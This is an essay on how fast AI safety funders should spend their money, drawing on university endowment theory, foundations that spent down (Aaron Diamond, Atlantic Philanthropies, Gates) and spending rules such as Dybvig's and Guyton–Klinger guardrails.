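A funder with several causes should rarely set ε at zero. If AI safety grants stopped being useful before Good Ventures had spent all its money, it could spend the rest on malaria nets, provided that markets and charities still worked much as they do now. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's donors, who give mainly to reduce risks from AI, might value leftover money much less.

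The main claim in the 2026 argument for saving is that money will do the most good during or after an intelligence explosion. People who expect this would choose a high ε. At ε = 20, a funder with an average of five years left would pay out 4 percent a year, less than many universities do.

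## Where intergenerational equity stops applying

A trustee who followed Tobin's principle would never spend 20 percent of a fund in a year, because that would leave very little for later beneficiaries. The principle makes sense for a university if four things are true:

- New beneficiaries keep arriving forever, as students do every September.
- Each generation needs about as much help as the one before.
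- A dollar does about as much good in one year as in any other.
- Donors gave their money on the understanding that the fund would last.

Tobin may not have held this view himself. Hansmann notes in *Why Do Universities Have Endowments?* (1990) that Tobin was describing how trustees think and did not clearly endorse their view.

### Testing the premises on AI safety

A scholarship fund can help the students of 2080 only if it still has money in 2080. But if AI safety research in 2027 helps prevent a catastrophe, everyone alive in 2080 benefits, even if the fund that paid for the research closed decades earlier. So a funder could care about future generations as much as any university trustee does and still spend everything within five years.

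The need for a fund can also end. Smallpox is the only human disease eradicated so far, but in *My new deadline*, Bill Gates expects polio and Guinea worm to follow within a couple of years. A permanent polio fund would then need a new purpose. The need for AI safety grants is much less steady than a university's need for scholarships. It could end, a risk that the hazard rate already measures, or it could grow if AI brings dangers that nobody is working on yet.

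A dollar's value can depend heavily on when a funder spends it. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Cari Tuna gives the example of lead poisoning, which Coefficient Giving identified as a possible focus in 2019 but acted on slowly, partly because it was waiting for more research. Lead damages children's brains irreversibly, so a later grant could not undo the harm done in the meantime. Similarly, a grant meant to change how a company trains an AI system has to arrive before the company trains it.

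The remaining argument for intergenerational equity is the promise to donors. Campbell and Sigalov suggest that a university that accepts an endowment gift commits itself to supporting an activity permanently, and that donors who want faster results can give for current use instead. Most AI safety money carries no such commitment. Tuna and Moskovitz are the main donors to their own foundation, and Tuna says they are approaching "a spend-down rate". If a donor did endow a permanent AI safety institute, its trustees would have to honor that wish, regardless of when they expected advanced AI to arrive.

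### Doubts about permanence at universities

Hansmann calls intergenerational equity "a singularly weak justification" for endowments even at universities. Future students will probably be richer than present ones, just as present ones are richer than their grandparents, so saving for them moves money from a poorer generation to a richer one. If equity were the only concern, universities should borrow now and raise tuition later to repay the debt.

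Hansmann also objects to ignoring future gifts, since a university that expects donations in 2040 has less reason to save for then. Most of what a university does is already an investment in the future, because a graduate or a discovery can be useful for decades. A university that adds a dollar to its endowment implicitly judges that the dollar will do more for the future in stocks and bonds than in teaching or research. An AI safety funder makes the same judgment when it holds shares instead of paying to train researchers.

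Another common defense is that an endowment protects a university in hard times. By Hansmann's estimate, Yale's endowment could have replaced all of the university's federal funding for 20 years. But when costs rose and government support stopped growing in the 1970s, Yale's spending from the endowment, net of new gifts to the endowment, averaged only 2.2 percent a year. That is hard to reconcile with keeping the money for emergencies.

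Tait argues in *Revisiting Henry Hansmann* (2025) that the purpose of endowments may change with circumstances. Tait thinks universities should now spend more from their endowments to protect their independence, because the federal government is withholding money from those it dislikes. Independence could matter to AI safety groups too. A group that evaluates Anthropic's models while relying on donations from Anthropic's employees might want its own reserve, although a few years' expenses would probably be enough.

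In *Why are University Endowments Large and Risky?*, Gilbert and Hrdlicka (2017) model a university that chooses between financial investments and its own projects. If it has many good projects, it spends quickly and keeps a small, safe endowment. If it has few, it invests in risky assets while it waits for better projects. A permanently large and risky endowment is therefore a sign that the university lacks good new projects, or that the people in charge don't want the university to grow. American universities kept more than 75 percent of their endowments in risky assets.

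The signal is less clear for AI safety funders, because a lock-up can force a donor to hold risky shares however good the available projects are. If a funder keeps a large block of one company's shares once it is free to sell, that is better evidence of its view of the field. The model also implies that a funder who thinks good projects have arrived should spend heavily on them and move the rest of the fund into safe assets.

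Gilbert and Hrdlicka find that even a university whose only aim is fairness between generations should take less risk. A risky portfolio with a high payout lets the present generation spend more while leaving later generations to bear the risk. Campbell and Martin's welfare condition does not reduce risk-taking in this way, so economists who accept Tobin's aim still disagree about what it requires.

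### The argument over higher payouts

In 2015 the law professor Victor Fleischer proposed that Congress make universities spend at least 8 percent of their endowments each year, when the average was about 4.5 percent. *Rebutting the endowment critics*, a reply by Charles Skorina, who recruits investment managers, cites the critics' estimate that such a rule would have left Yale with $10 billion instead of $24 billion if it had been adopted in 1990.

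Yale would then have received $800 million a year from an 8 percent payout, less than the $1.08 billion that 4.5 percent of the larger fund provides. But it would have spent more in the earlier years. If a fund pays out a share s at the start of each year, its payment in year n is proportional to

s × (1 − s)ⁿ⁻¹,

multiplied by investment growth, which is the same for two funds with the same portfolio. An 8 percent payout therefore provides more money than a 4.5 percent payout in each of the first 16 years, whatever the market does. A 20 percent payout beats a 5 percent payout in each of the first nine. A university that expects to last for centuries can reasonably prefer the slower rate, but a funder who expects its grants to matter for less than a decade would have less to spend in nearly every year that counted.

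Campaigners have put a similar argument to foundations. Who Gives' *Raid the Vault* asks whether "compounded interest or compounded impact" is better, though answering that requires evidence about particular grants. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that more than 70 foundations pledged to increase their grants after the federal government cut its support for nonprofits in 2025. They were treating that year's need as unusual, and Tobin's principle doesn't allow for unusual need.

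Defenders of large endowments reply that permanence is useful in itself. Marginal Revolution's *Why do universities have endowments?* (2011) argues that a large fund lets a university make credible promises to good faculty, and that alumni would rather support something lasting than a plan to rise in the rankings for 20 years and then fade. Crooked Timber's *Private University Endowments* (2008) discusses the legal scholar Lawrence Solum's argument that society benefits from stable institutions producing knowledge independently of markets and elections. AI safety researchers want stability too, but a five-year grant can provide most of what they need.

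### Foundations that chose a closing date

Aaron and Irene Diamond, a New York property developer and his wife, decided in 1984 that their foundation should spend all its money within ten years of starting work. Aaron died a few weeks later. Nash (2006) reports in *The Aaron Diamond Foundation* that other board members told the foundation's new adviser, Vincent McGee, about the ten-year limit and added, "of course we're not going to pay attention to that". Irene Diamond spent nearly $20 million of her own money on legal fees and settlements to remove those board members. The new board then set a closing date of December 31, 1996.

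Even with a deadline, the foundation started slowly. It had $150 million when it began looking for grantees in 1986, according to the Center for Strategic Philanthropy and Civil Society's *Aaron Diamond Foundation*. It granted $3.1 million that fiscal year (2 percent of its initial assets) and $8.9 million the next (6 percent). Philanthropy Roundtable's *Aaron Diamond Foundation Unmasks HIV's Weak Spots* puts its total spending at $220 million, so it must have averaged about $23 million a year from 1988 until it closed.

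The foundation's early medical grants covered heart disease, cancer, Alzheimer's disease and other problems. An adviser then persuaded the board to concentrate on AIDS, which had far less funding than heart disease or cancer and killed 3,190 New Yorkers in 1987. That October the city's health commissioner proposed an AIDS research laboratory. The laboratory opened in 1991, and its scientists helped develop the drug combinations that made HIV a treatable infection. By the time the foundation closed, the laboratory had enough other donors to continue.

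The Diamonds chose the ten-year limit before their foundation had made AIDS a priority, so the epidemic cannot explain the limit, although HuffPost's *Urgent Community Health Problem* describes Irene Diamond as driven by urgency about AIDS. The epidemic did make fast spending more valuable. The laboratory took more than three years to open even with a willing funder, which suggests that a funder with five years left should start any new institution almost immediately.

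The Atlantic Philanthropies, founded by Chuck Feeney, decided in 2002 to spend everything, and made more than $8 billion in grants over its life. Its *Harvest Time* (2015) describes a plan with three stages: a gradual increase in grants, about a decade of fairly level grantmaking, and three or four years of winding down. When grants stay level while the fund shrinks, the payout rate rises each year.

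By 2012 Atlantic Philanthropies had $2.2 billion left, including $1.3 billion still to grant, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Atlantic Philanthropies Lays Out Strategy for 2016 Wind-Down* (2012). The other $900 million was presumably for existing promises and running costs. The foundation's *Operating for Limited Life* (2020) describes how its finance team planned investment sales to pay for grants. According to a summary by Giving Compass, one of its lessons is to move into less volatile investments as the final years of grantmaking approach, which a university with no final year never has to do.

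The foundation promised its last grants in 2016 and closed in September 2020 (Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, 2021). Until it closed, it still needed staff to oversee grants and help grantees find other support. A funder with a five-year horizon that left the same gap would have to promise its last grant after about one year. It would do better to shorten its final grants, or to pay them early and leave the grantees to manage the money.

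The Gates Foundation's charter originally called for it to close several decades after its founders' deaths. In 2025 Bill Gates moved the closing date to December 31, 2045, and said the foundation would spend more than $200 billion before then. He said he made the change because there were urgent problems to solve and because he believed the foundation could reach its goals sooner.

The new date has not produced a very high payout rate. When Gates announced it, the foundation had $77 billion and expected about $107 billion more from him, according to PBS News' *Bill Gates pledges remaining fortune to Gates Foundation* (2025). Its $9 billion budget for 2026 is 12 percent of that endowment but only 4.9 percent of the combined $184 billion. Spread equally over 20 years, that total would provide $9.2 billion a year, so the budget is close to what the foundation could spend each year if its investments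 only kept up with inflation.

The Gates Foundation plans to keep spending $9 billion a year for five years, regardless of how markets perform, and then to spend more, according to Fortune's *Gates Foundation doubles down on foreign aid as U.S. government largely withdraws* (2026). To reach $200 billion in total spending, it would have to average more than $10 billion a year from 2031 to 2045. Beasley (2026) reports that it is also cutting up to 500 jobs over five years, and GeekWire reports that it has capped its operating costs at $1.25 billion a year. Gates hopes a known timetable will give the foundation's partners more certainty.

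All three foundations gave themselves at least a decade, so they are weak evidence that anyone could spend billions well in three years. A closing date also may not change a foundation's work much. Nonprofit Quarterly (2016) cites a survey of 850 foundations in which those with limited lives were hard to distinguish from traditional ones.

### What the law requires

American private foundations must pay out at least 5 percent a year but have no maximum, so a foundation can spend everything next year unless its own rules or its donors' conditions prevent it. The minimum can be too high for a permanent fund. The portfolio that Elm Wealth analyzed could sustain a payout of only 4.2 percent, so a foundation that held it and paid 5 percent would typically lose about a third of its real value over 50 years.

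Universities and other charities face pressure in the opposite direction. The state laws that protect the long-run value of their endowments follow a model act, the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act, or UPMIFA. Some states adopted an optional clause under which spending more than 7 percent of an endowment's average value in a year is presumed imprudent. Gilbert and Hrdlicka treat this as a ceiling and argue that it stops universities from paying for good projects. But a board can rebut the presumption by showing it had good reasons.

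The clause applies only to money that a donor has restricted as endowment. It doesn't cover reserves that a charity chose to set aside, which made up about a third of the average university endowment in Hansmann's 1985 figures. Donors with short timelines can therefore keep a gift outside the clause by stating that the charity may spend all of it at any time.

A limited liability company (LLC) used for giving is legally an ordinary company and, like a donor-advised fund, has no minimum payout. Its owner gets no tax deduction for putting money in, unlike a donor to a donor-advised fund, but can use the money for political work, invest it in businesses or take it back. The law thus leaves the payout rate almost entirely to the owners of much of the new AI wealth, including the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund.

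### The case for waiting

Patient philanthropy is the view that donors can often do more good by investing for decades and giving later. The money grows in the meantime, and later donors may know more about what works. Philip Trammell has modeled the idea formally, but Hansmann's figures are enough to show the basic argument. University endowments had earned about 4 percent a year after inflation, while income per person had grown by about 2 percent. At those rates, a dollar would grow to $7.11 over 50 years, and the average income would become 2.7 times as high. If doubling people's incomes halves the value of an extra dollar to them, the $7.11 would do 2.6 times as much good as the dollar would have done at the start.

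The result depends on how quickly extra money loses value as incomes rise. If doubling incomes cuts the value of a dollar to a quarter, the advantage of waiting falls to almost exactly zero. A hazard rate, the yearly chance that the money stops being useful, also reduces the advantage. In the case more favorable to waiting, waiting is better only if the hazard rate is below about 2 percent. That threshold is close to the rate implied by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, but far below the rates implied by shorter timelines.

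A funder can have a good reason to save even if its investments don't grow. If transformative AI arrived in 2045 but the field had run out of money in 2031, many of its researchers would have found other careers, and new funders would need years to rebuild their teams. People who cared about the problem in 2040 could also fairly complain that earlier funders had ignored the possibility of a long wait.

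### Dividing money between possible futures

Intergenerational equity applies to a university endowment because the students of 2027 and 2050 will both exist and both have a claim on the money. Short and long AI timelines, however, cannot both come true. A reserve for grants in 2045 helps people only if AI safety grants still matter then, so the funder has to weigh possible futures by their probability instead of dividing the money fairly between generations.

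Suppose a fund has $10 billion that only keeps up with inflation. Its grants will matter for either five years or 25 years, and the funder won't know which until the first five are over. Let q be the chance of the longer period. The fund spends c in each of the first five years and, if the grants still matter, d in each of the next 20, so

5c + 20d = $10 billion.

A dollar spent in the first five years is useful in both futures, while a dollar saved for later is useful only with probability q. In the best plan, moving a dollar from one period to the other brings no expected gain. With the diminishing-returns parameter γ, the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to spending raised to the power γ, so

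1/c^γ = q/d^γ, and therefore d = q^(1/γ) × c.

With even chances and γ = 1, later yearly budgets should be half as large as early ones. The fund would spend $667 million a year for five years and then $333 million a year, so it would still have two-thirds of its money in reserve after year five. The next table gives the reserve for other beliefs.

| Chance that grants matter for only five years | Kept for later, γ = 0.5 | Kept for later, γ = 1 | Kept for later, γ = 2 |
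|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 69% | 75% | 78% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 74% |
| 75% | 20% | 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 4% | 29% | 56% |

A funder who is 75 percent confident in short timelines and has γ = 1 would still save half its money, because if timelines are long it will have 20 more years to fund. It would spend $1 billion a year at first, then $250 million a year. If the short timeline came true, it would have $5 billion left that could do nothing for AI safety.

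These reserves are probably too large for most AI safety funders. The calculation gives early and late grants the same value, but a researcher trained in 2027 may still be working in 2040, and early grants may influence decisions that later grants cannot reverse. If early grants did twice as much good, a funder who saw a 50 percent chance of a short future should act as if the chance were 75 percent, and at γ = 1 its reserve would fall from 67 to 50 percent.

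A funder can also spend more early if it expects other donors to give later, as Hansmann argued about future gifts to universities. Suppose other donors would give the field $200 million a year after the first five years if its work still mattered. With even chances, γ = 1 and equally useful early and late grants, the fund could raise its early budget from $667 million to $933 million a year, keeping 53 percent of its money for later instead of 67 percent. If those donors then gave to other causes, the field would have $267 million a year in the long future, a fifth less than if the funder had never counted on them.

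## Spending rules that respond to falls in asset value

The $10 billion fund in the last example kept its value after inflation, but a fund held in one AI company's shares could lose most of its value within the first five years. Its owner would then have to decide how much of the loss to pass on to grantees. Economists and financial planners have designed several rules that fall between paying a fixed percentage and paying a fixed sum, and some also change how the fund invests after a loss.

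### A budget that never falls

Dybvig worked out how a fund can promise never to cut its budget and still own shares. Write C for the yearly budget (Dybvig's own symbol is s), W for the fund's value and r for the riskless rate after inflation. The strategy has four steps:

1. Calculate the cost of paying the present budget forever from riskless assets. This is C/r (Dybvig's s/r), the sum that earns C in interest every year.
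2. Set that amount aside in safe assets, such as inflation-linked government bonds.
3. Treat the remainder, W − C/r, as a cushion, and put K times the cushion in shares.
4. Keep the budget level until it drops below a chosen share of the fund, r*. Then raise it to r* × W, and treat the new level as the one that can never fall.

Suppose r is 3.5 percent, r* is 1.5 percent and K is 1. A fund of 100 starts with a budget of 1.5. Paying that forever takes 43 in bonds, which leaves 57 for shares. If the shares halve in value, the fund drops to 71, but the bonds still cover the budget, so grantees lose nothing. If the shares double instead, the fund grows to 157 and the budget rises to 2.4. Paying that forever takes 67 in bonds, so the fund sells shares worth about 24 to buy the extra bonds.

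The payout rate therefore moves between r* and r. It rises toward 3.5 percent as the fund loses value. If it reached 3.5 percent, the whole fund would be in bonds and could never benefit from a recovery in share prices.

The strategy does well when markets keep rising or keep falling, but it loses out when they fall and then recover. If the shares halve and then double, the fund in the example returns to 100, ignoring interest and spending. A fund that always kept 57 percent in shares would have bought more of them at the low price and finished with 112.

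Dybvig tested the strategy on American data from the decades after the Second World War. The comparison fund kept half its money in shares and half in government bonds, and paid out 4.5 percent of its five-year average value each year. Its real spending dipped sharply in the mid-1980s. The protected fund's spending never fell, but its spending rate started at 1.5 percent.

The test used a riskless rate of 3.5 percent, which Dybvig considered "a bit high" and which exceeded the average past return on short-term government bonds. At 2 percent, a budget of 1.5 would tie up 75 of the fund's 100 instead of 43. Dybvig recommends testing the strategy in many simulated markets before choosing K and r*, instead of relying on one stretch of history.

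### What a permanent promise costs an AI safety funder

Dybvig also derived K and r* from a funder's preferences, by adding a ban on cuts to the problem that Merton had solved. Let δ be the yearly rate at which the funder discounts later spending, which for an AI safety funder is pure time preference plus the hazard rate. Define

κ = (μ − r)² / (2σ²)

and

b = [√((δ + κ − r)² + 4rκ) − (δ + κ − r)] / (2r).

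Then

K = (μ − r) / (bσ²) and r* = r(1 − b/γ).

The volatile share from earlier sections has an expected real return of 20 percent and a volatility of 60 percent. If r is 2 percent, the hazard rate is 20 percent and γ is 2, the formulas give b = 0.20, K = 2.5 and r* = 1.8 percent. A funder who expected to have five years left would start by paying out 1.8 percent a year, but would pay out about 12 percent without the ban on cuts.

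The hazard rate makes so little difference because the promise never to cut the budget has no end date. The period might last 50 years, and the funder has to be able to pay for all 50. Its initial spending rate therefore can't exceed the riskless rate, however impatient it is.

In one of Dybvig's examples, a board's answers to questions about its preferences imply a δ of 17.7 percent, which Dybvig calls "probably unreasonably large". A δ of that size is unreasonably large for a university, but it is close to the 17 percent hazard rate implied by Metaculus's median date for general AI.

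The formulas also assume that the fund can sell shares continuously as prices fall. If the shares lose a fraction L of their value overnight, some of the cushion remains only if L is less than 1/K. With K = 2.5, a sudden fall of 40 percent would wipe out the cushion, and a larger fall would leave the fund unable to cover the promised budget. With K = 1, the safe part covers the budget even if the shares become worthless, so a fund that holds a single company's shares has good reason to keep K at or below 1.

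### Letting the budget shrink slowly

A weaker promise costs less. If the budget may fall by up to d a year, the safe assets needed to support it drop from C/r to

C / (r + d),

because the fund can spend some of its capital as well as the interest. At a riskless rate of 3.5 percent, a budget of 4.5 that can never fall would take 129 in safe assets, more than a fund of 100 has. If the budget may shrink by 5 percent a year, it takes 53.

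Dybvig tested this version with the same 5 percent limit and a starting payout of 4.5 percent. Spending followed almost the same pattern as in a traditional fund that pays out a share of its average value, and he concluded that "the protection is not worth much". A budget that falls by 5 percent a year halves in about 14 years, so grantees can still lose a lot during a long slump.

Grantees would lose less over five years, but the starting payout is still too low for a funder with a short horizon. The payout rate cannot start above r + d, which is 7 percent when r is 2 percent and d is 5 percent. To start at 15 percent and hold any shares, the fund would have to allow cuts of more than 13 percent a year.

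A fund can also set a minimum budget instead of limiting how fast it cuts spending. *Utility maximization with ratchet and drawdown constraints on consumption* (2021) describes a model by Arun (2012) in which spending may never fall below a fixed fraction of its past peak. If that fraction is one half and the riskless rate is 3.5 percent, a fund with a peak budget of 4.5 would need 64 in safe assets to guarantee the minimum of 2.25. A laboratory that could survive on half its best year's income might find this guarantee more useful than a slow decline.

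### A promise for five years

A funder who needs to protect its grantees for only a few years can afford a much stronger promise. To guarantee payments of C at the end of each of the next n years, it needs

C/(1 + r) + C/(1 + r)² + … + C/(1 + r)ⁿ.

The table gives the cost of guaranteeing 10 a year.

| Length of the promise | Riskless rate 0% | Riskless rate 2% | Riskless rate 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
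| 3 years | 30 | 29 | 28 |
| 5 years | 50 | 47 | 45 |
| 10 years | 100 | 90 | 81 |
| 30 years | 300 | 224 | 173 |
| Forever | No sum is enough | 500 | 250 |

At 2 percent interest, a permanent promise costs more than ten times as much as a five-year one.

This largely answers an objection from Mork and colleagues. Norway's oil fund was worth about $1.3 trillion in 2022 and gave $30 billion to the government budget that year. Mork and colleagues point out that if the riskless rate were 2.5 percent, promising never to reduce that yearly sum would require putting almost the whole fund in riskless assets. But guaranteeing $30 billion a year for only five years would take about $139 billion, or 11 percent of the fund.

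Dybvig suggests a rolling version, in which a fund with a five-year horizon promises budgets for the next five years. Each year it adds a budget for one more year, at whatever level it can then afford. The fund could also cut budgets it had already promised, but Dybvig says this would make "a bit of a mockery of the process".

Many AI safety funders already make promises of this kind through multi-year grants. The simplest way to protect a grant is to sell enough shares when signing it to cover the remaining payments. With a grant like Coefficient Giving's three-year, $68 million grant to Epoch AI, the funder would pay about $23 million immediately and put about $45 million in safe assets that mature when the later payments are due.

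In the earlier example of staggered three-year grants, a 75 percent fall in share prices left the fund with only the 20 it already owed. If it had kept 20 in safe assets and the other 60 in shares, the same fall would have left it with 35, enough to pay the 20 it owed and spend 15 on renewals or new grants.

A lock-up makes this difficult. Dybvig allows the risky part of a fund to include assets that are hard to sell, provided the fund can move enough of its other assets into the safe part when it needs to. A donor whose whole fortune is in locked-up shares has no safe part, so any multi-year grant depends on the share price when the lock-up ends. The donor could promise only what its cash covers, or tell grantees that later payments depend on the value of the shares.

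### Guardrails

Financial planners usually prefer a rule that needs no special portfolio. Jonathan Guyton, a planner, and William Klinger, a computer scientist, designed the best-known one for retirees. The retiree chooses a starting withdrawal rate and raises the withdrawal with inflation, except after a year in which the portfolio lost money. Two "guardrails" then limit how far the withdrawal rate can drift:

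- If the withdrawal rises above 1.2 times the starting rate, as a share of the current portfolio, the retiree cuts it by 10 percent.
- If it falls below 0.8 times the starting rate, the retiree raises it by 10 percent.

Morningstar gives the example of a retiree who starts with $1 million, withdraws 4 percent and then loses 30 percent of the portfolio. The next withdrawal would be about $41,000, or 6.1 percent of the remaining $672,000. That exceeds the 4.8 percent limit, so the retiree takes about $37,000 instead, which is still 5.5 percent of the portfolio. Unless the market recovers, the retiree will have to cut again the following year.

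These cuts can add up. Early Retirement Now's *The Ultimate Guide to Safe Withdrawal Rates* (2017) tested a simplified version on a person who retired in January 1966 with 80 percent of their money in American shares. A retiree who followed the ordinary 4 percent rule would have run out of money after 28 years. The guardrails prevented that, but at a high price:

| Starting withdrawal rate | Largest fall in real withdrawals | Average withdrawal, as a share of the starting portfolio |
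|---|---|---|
| 4% | 59% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 66% | 3.0% |
| 6% | 69% | 3.2% |

Withdrawals can fall further than the portfolio because the retiree cuts them as it falls but doesn't raise them again until the withdrawal rate reaches the lower limit. A portfolio might lose more than half its value, prompting several cuts, and then recover to half its starting value. If the withdrawal rate is then just above 0.8 times the starting rate, the retiree receives about 40 percent of the original income (0.5 × 0.8) and still doesn't qualify for a raise.

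The test applied the rule every month, so the cuts came faster than Guyton and Klinger intended. When a reader objected, Early Retirement Now replied that with yearly checks, someone who retired in 1965 would still have taken six 10 percent cuts in a row, reducing a $40,000 income to $21,000, and the recovery would have been slower. When Early Retirement Now later spread each cut over a year, income fell about as low but stayed there longer, because the retiree had spent more of the portfolio while income was falling.

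Morningstar's simulations are more favorable to flexible rules in general. Retirees who adjust withdrawals as their portfolio rises and falls can start at up to 5.7 percent, compared with 3.9 percent for a constant real income, although Morningstar doesn't let the flexible withdrawals fall below 90 percent of their starting level. The flexible rules that allow higher starting rates generally make later income harder to predict.

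Guardrails suit a portfolio that loses a third of its value in a very bad year. Suppose a fund holds 100 in AI shares and pays out 15, and the shares then lose 70 percent. The fund has 25.5 left, and a 10 percent cut reduces the next payment only to 13.5. After another 10 percent cut, the following payment would be 12.15, but the fund would have only 12. Guyton and Klinger's original rule would protect a funder with a five-year horizon even less, because it allows no cuts in the last 15 years of a retirement plan.

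A funder could fix this by making larger cuts, but a cut large enough to bring the payout rate back to 15 percent after a 70 percent loss would remove nearly all the smoothing. Vanguard's version of the rule, which Morningstar also tested, limits real cuts to 2.5 percent a year. After the same loss, cuts of that size would take 48 years to bring the rate back to 15 percent, even if the fund stopped shrinking.

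### Cutting by more than the loss

Mork and colleagues reach a very different conclusion. In their model, the people who depend on a fund are used to a certain level of spending, called a "soft social norm". Spending less than the norm is painful but possible. They set γ to 6 when spending is below the norm and 2 when it is above, so an extra dollar loses value slowly as spending rises above the norm but becomes much more valuable as spending falls below it.

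If the fund is above the norm and loses money, it should usually cut spending by a larger percentage than it has lost. The size of the cut follows from the share of the fund invested in risky assets. In the main example, a fund with a γ of 2 at all levels would hold 75 percent in shares, and one with a γ of 6 would hold 25 percent. The best share for a fund with a norm lies between these and falls as the fund gets poorer. For a small loss,

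percentage cut in spending = percentage loss × (75% / current share in risky assets)

when spending is above the norm. A fund with 50 percent in shares that lost 2 percent of its value would cut spending by 3 percent. Below the norm, 25 percent replaces 75 percent in the formula, so the cut is smaller than the loss.

The larger cut acts as insurance for a fund just above the norm, which gives up some spending it can easily spare to make a later fall below the norm less likely. The fund also moves money out of shares after a loss, so it may sell when prices are low. In the model, the best spending rate for a fund far below the norm is very low, because getting back above the norm would bring such a large benefit.

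But the model supports a low payout rate more strongly than large spending cuts after losses. Mork and colleagues simulated a fund that always kept 28.9 percent in shares and paid out 2.1 percent, instead of adjusting optimally to gains and losses. This was only as bad as losing 0.3 percent of the fund at the start. Raising the payout rate to 3.3 percent with the same portfolio was as bad as losing 21 percent, and smoothing the spending didn't help.

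Those simulations used diversified shares with a volatility of 18 percent and assumed that the fund would last forever. Neither is true of most AI safety funders. With a volatility of 60 percent, a budget set by a fixed payout rate could fall from well above the norm to well below it in a single year. The 2.1 percent payout also reflects a norm that grows by 1.9 percent a year indefinitely, and a funder with a five-year horizon can almost ignore that growth.

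### Why the rules disagree

The rules differ mainly in what they assume makes a budget cut harmful.

| Rule | Budget after a loss | Investments after a loss | Main harm it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed percentage (Merton) | Falls in proportion | Buys shares to restore the old mix | Low spending in general |
| Dybvig | Stays level | Keeps the safe part intact | Any cut at all |
| Guyton–Klinger | Falls in steps of 10 percent | Restores the old mix | Running out of money |
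| Soft social norm | Usually falls by more than the loss | Moves toward safe assets | Spending below a familiar level |

Dybvig's rule is the extreme case of the model in *Duesenberry's Theory of Consumption* (2018), which penalizes both raising and cutting a budget. The rule is the best plan when there is no penalty for raising the budget and an infinite penalty for cutting it. *Consumption adjustment with mean-reverting risk premia* (2026) likewise treats the never-cut rule as the limit as the penalty for cutting grows. With a large but finite penalty, a funder would hold its budget steady through small losses and cut it after large ones.

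In the general model, raising a budget is worthwhile only if the cost of raising it is less than 1/δ years' worth of the extra benefit, or five years' worth at a hazard rate of 20 percent. A funder with short timelines should therefore hesitate to expand if doing so would take years of disruption, even if it can easily afford the grants.

The soft-norm model attaches no penalty to cutting spending in itself. If the norm is 10, a cut from 20 to 15 does little harm, but a cut from 10 to 5 does a lot. This is why its optimal policy includes early, large cuts, while the optimal policy in Dybvig's model includes none.

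Each description fits part of an AI safety funder's work. Cutting existing grants resembles Dybvig's case because it can break up trained research teams, but declining a new application causes no such damage. A funder could back its existing grants with safe assets and cut new grants by a larger percentage than its assets have fallen. Cutting new grants would also help it renew the best existing ones. Its total budget would then fall quickly without any laboratory having to break a contract.

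### One fund under five rules

Suppose a fund of 100 in AI shares aims to spend 15 at the start of each of five years. During the first year, after the first payment, the shares either fall by 70 percent or triple. They then stay flat, and cash earns nothing. The funder is considering five rules:

- pay 5 percent of the fund's current value;
- pay 15 percent of its current value;
- pay 15 percent of its average value over three years, with earlier values of 100;
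- pay a fixed 15;
- pay 15 from a reserve of 45 in cash for three years, keep the other 55 in shares, and use the shares for the last two payments.

If the shares fall by 70 percent, the results are:

| Rule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total spent | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of value | 5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 10.3 | 23.2 |
| 15% of value | 15 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 27.2 | 13.3 |
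| 15% of three-year average | 15 | 11.3 | 7.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 36.9 | 3.6 |
| Fixed 15 | 15 | 15 | 10.5 | 0 | 0 | 40.5 | 0 |
| Cash reserve | 15 | 15 | 15 | 8.25 | 8.25 | 61.5 | 0 |

The fixed rule runs out of money in the third year, an example of sequence-of-returns risk. The 5 percent rule keeps the most money but pays grantees only 10.3 in the five years that matter. The reserve pays three full budgets and then a little over half the planned amount, because only 55 of the original 100 was exposed to the fall.

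If the shares triple, the results are:

| Rule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total spent | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of value | 5 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 12.9 | 12.2 | 57.9 | 232.1 |
| 15% of value | 15 | 38.3 | 32.5 | 27.6 | 23.5 | 136.9 | 133.1 |
| 15% of three-year average | 15 | 22.8 | 29.4 | 34.5 | 30.2 | 131.8 | 138.2 |
| Fixed 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 75 | 195 |
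| Cash reserve | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 75 | 135 |

Just after the shares triple, the fund with a reserve holds 195, which is 60 less than the 255 held by a fund that made the same first payment and kept everything in shares. If the shares had fallen instead, the fund with a reserve would have held 46.5, which is 21 more than the other fund's 25.5.

A funder who valued every dollar equally would accept that trade only if the chance of the fall were at least about 74 percent. But the all-share fund is ten times richer after the rise than after the fall. If γ is 1 and the fund's budget is also ten times larger after the rise, an extra dollar does ten times as much good after the fall, and the reserve is worth having even if the fall is much less likely.

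For each set of five payments after the fall, the next table gives the constant yearly budget that would do as much good at γ = 2.

| Rule | Equivalent level budget after the fall |
|---|---|
| 5% of value | 1.5 |
| 15% of value | 3.5 |
| 15% of three-year average | 3.4 |
| Fixed 15 | 0 |
| Cash reserve | 11.3 |

The three-year average spends nearly 10 more than the plain 15 percent rule but does slightly less good, because it leaves so little for the last two years. The fixed rule scores zero because the formula gives that score to any plan that includes a year with no spending. This is too harsh if other donors would fund the grantees in that year, but reasonable if the grantees depend on one funder.

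The reserve rule looks weak after the rise only because it never increases its budget, whereas Dybvig's strategy would. Once the shares had tripled, the fund could sell them all and spend its 195 in four equal annual payments of 48.75. Alternatively, it could raise the budget to 30 a year, hold 120 in cash to guarantee those payments, and keep 75 in shares. The budget would then be safe even if the shares fell by 70 percent.

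A more cautious funder could start with 75 in cash, enough for all five payments of 15, and keep 25 in shares. After the first payment, it would hold 67.5 if the shares fell or 135 if they tripled. Guaranteeing the same payments forever would require 750 at 2 percent interest.

A fund has to set up either reserve before the fall, because guaranteeing the four remaining payments afterward would take 60 in cash, and the all-share fund would have only 25.5.

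## Spending from shares in AI companies

In the examples so far, the value of an extra dollar has depended only on how much the fund could spend. Shares in AI companies complicate this because their price is linked to the problem that AI safety funders are trying to solve. The price tends to rise when AI progresses faster than investors expected. The higher price also makes other AI safety donors richer, since most of them hold similar shares. The faster progress may increase the need for safety work or leave too little time for it to help.

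A funder has a reason to keep its shares in AI companies if the need for AI safety funding grows faster than the supply when share prices rise, and a reason to sell if the supply grows faster.

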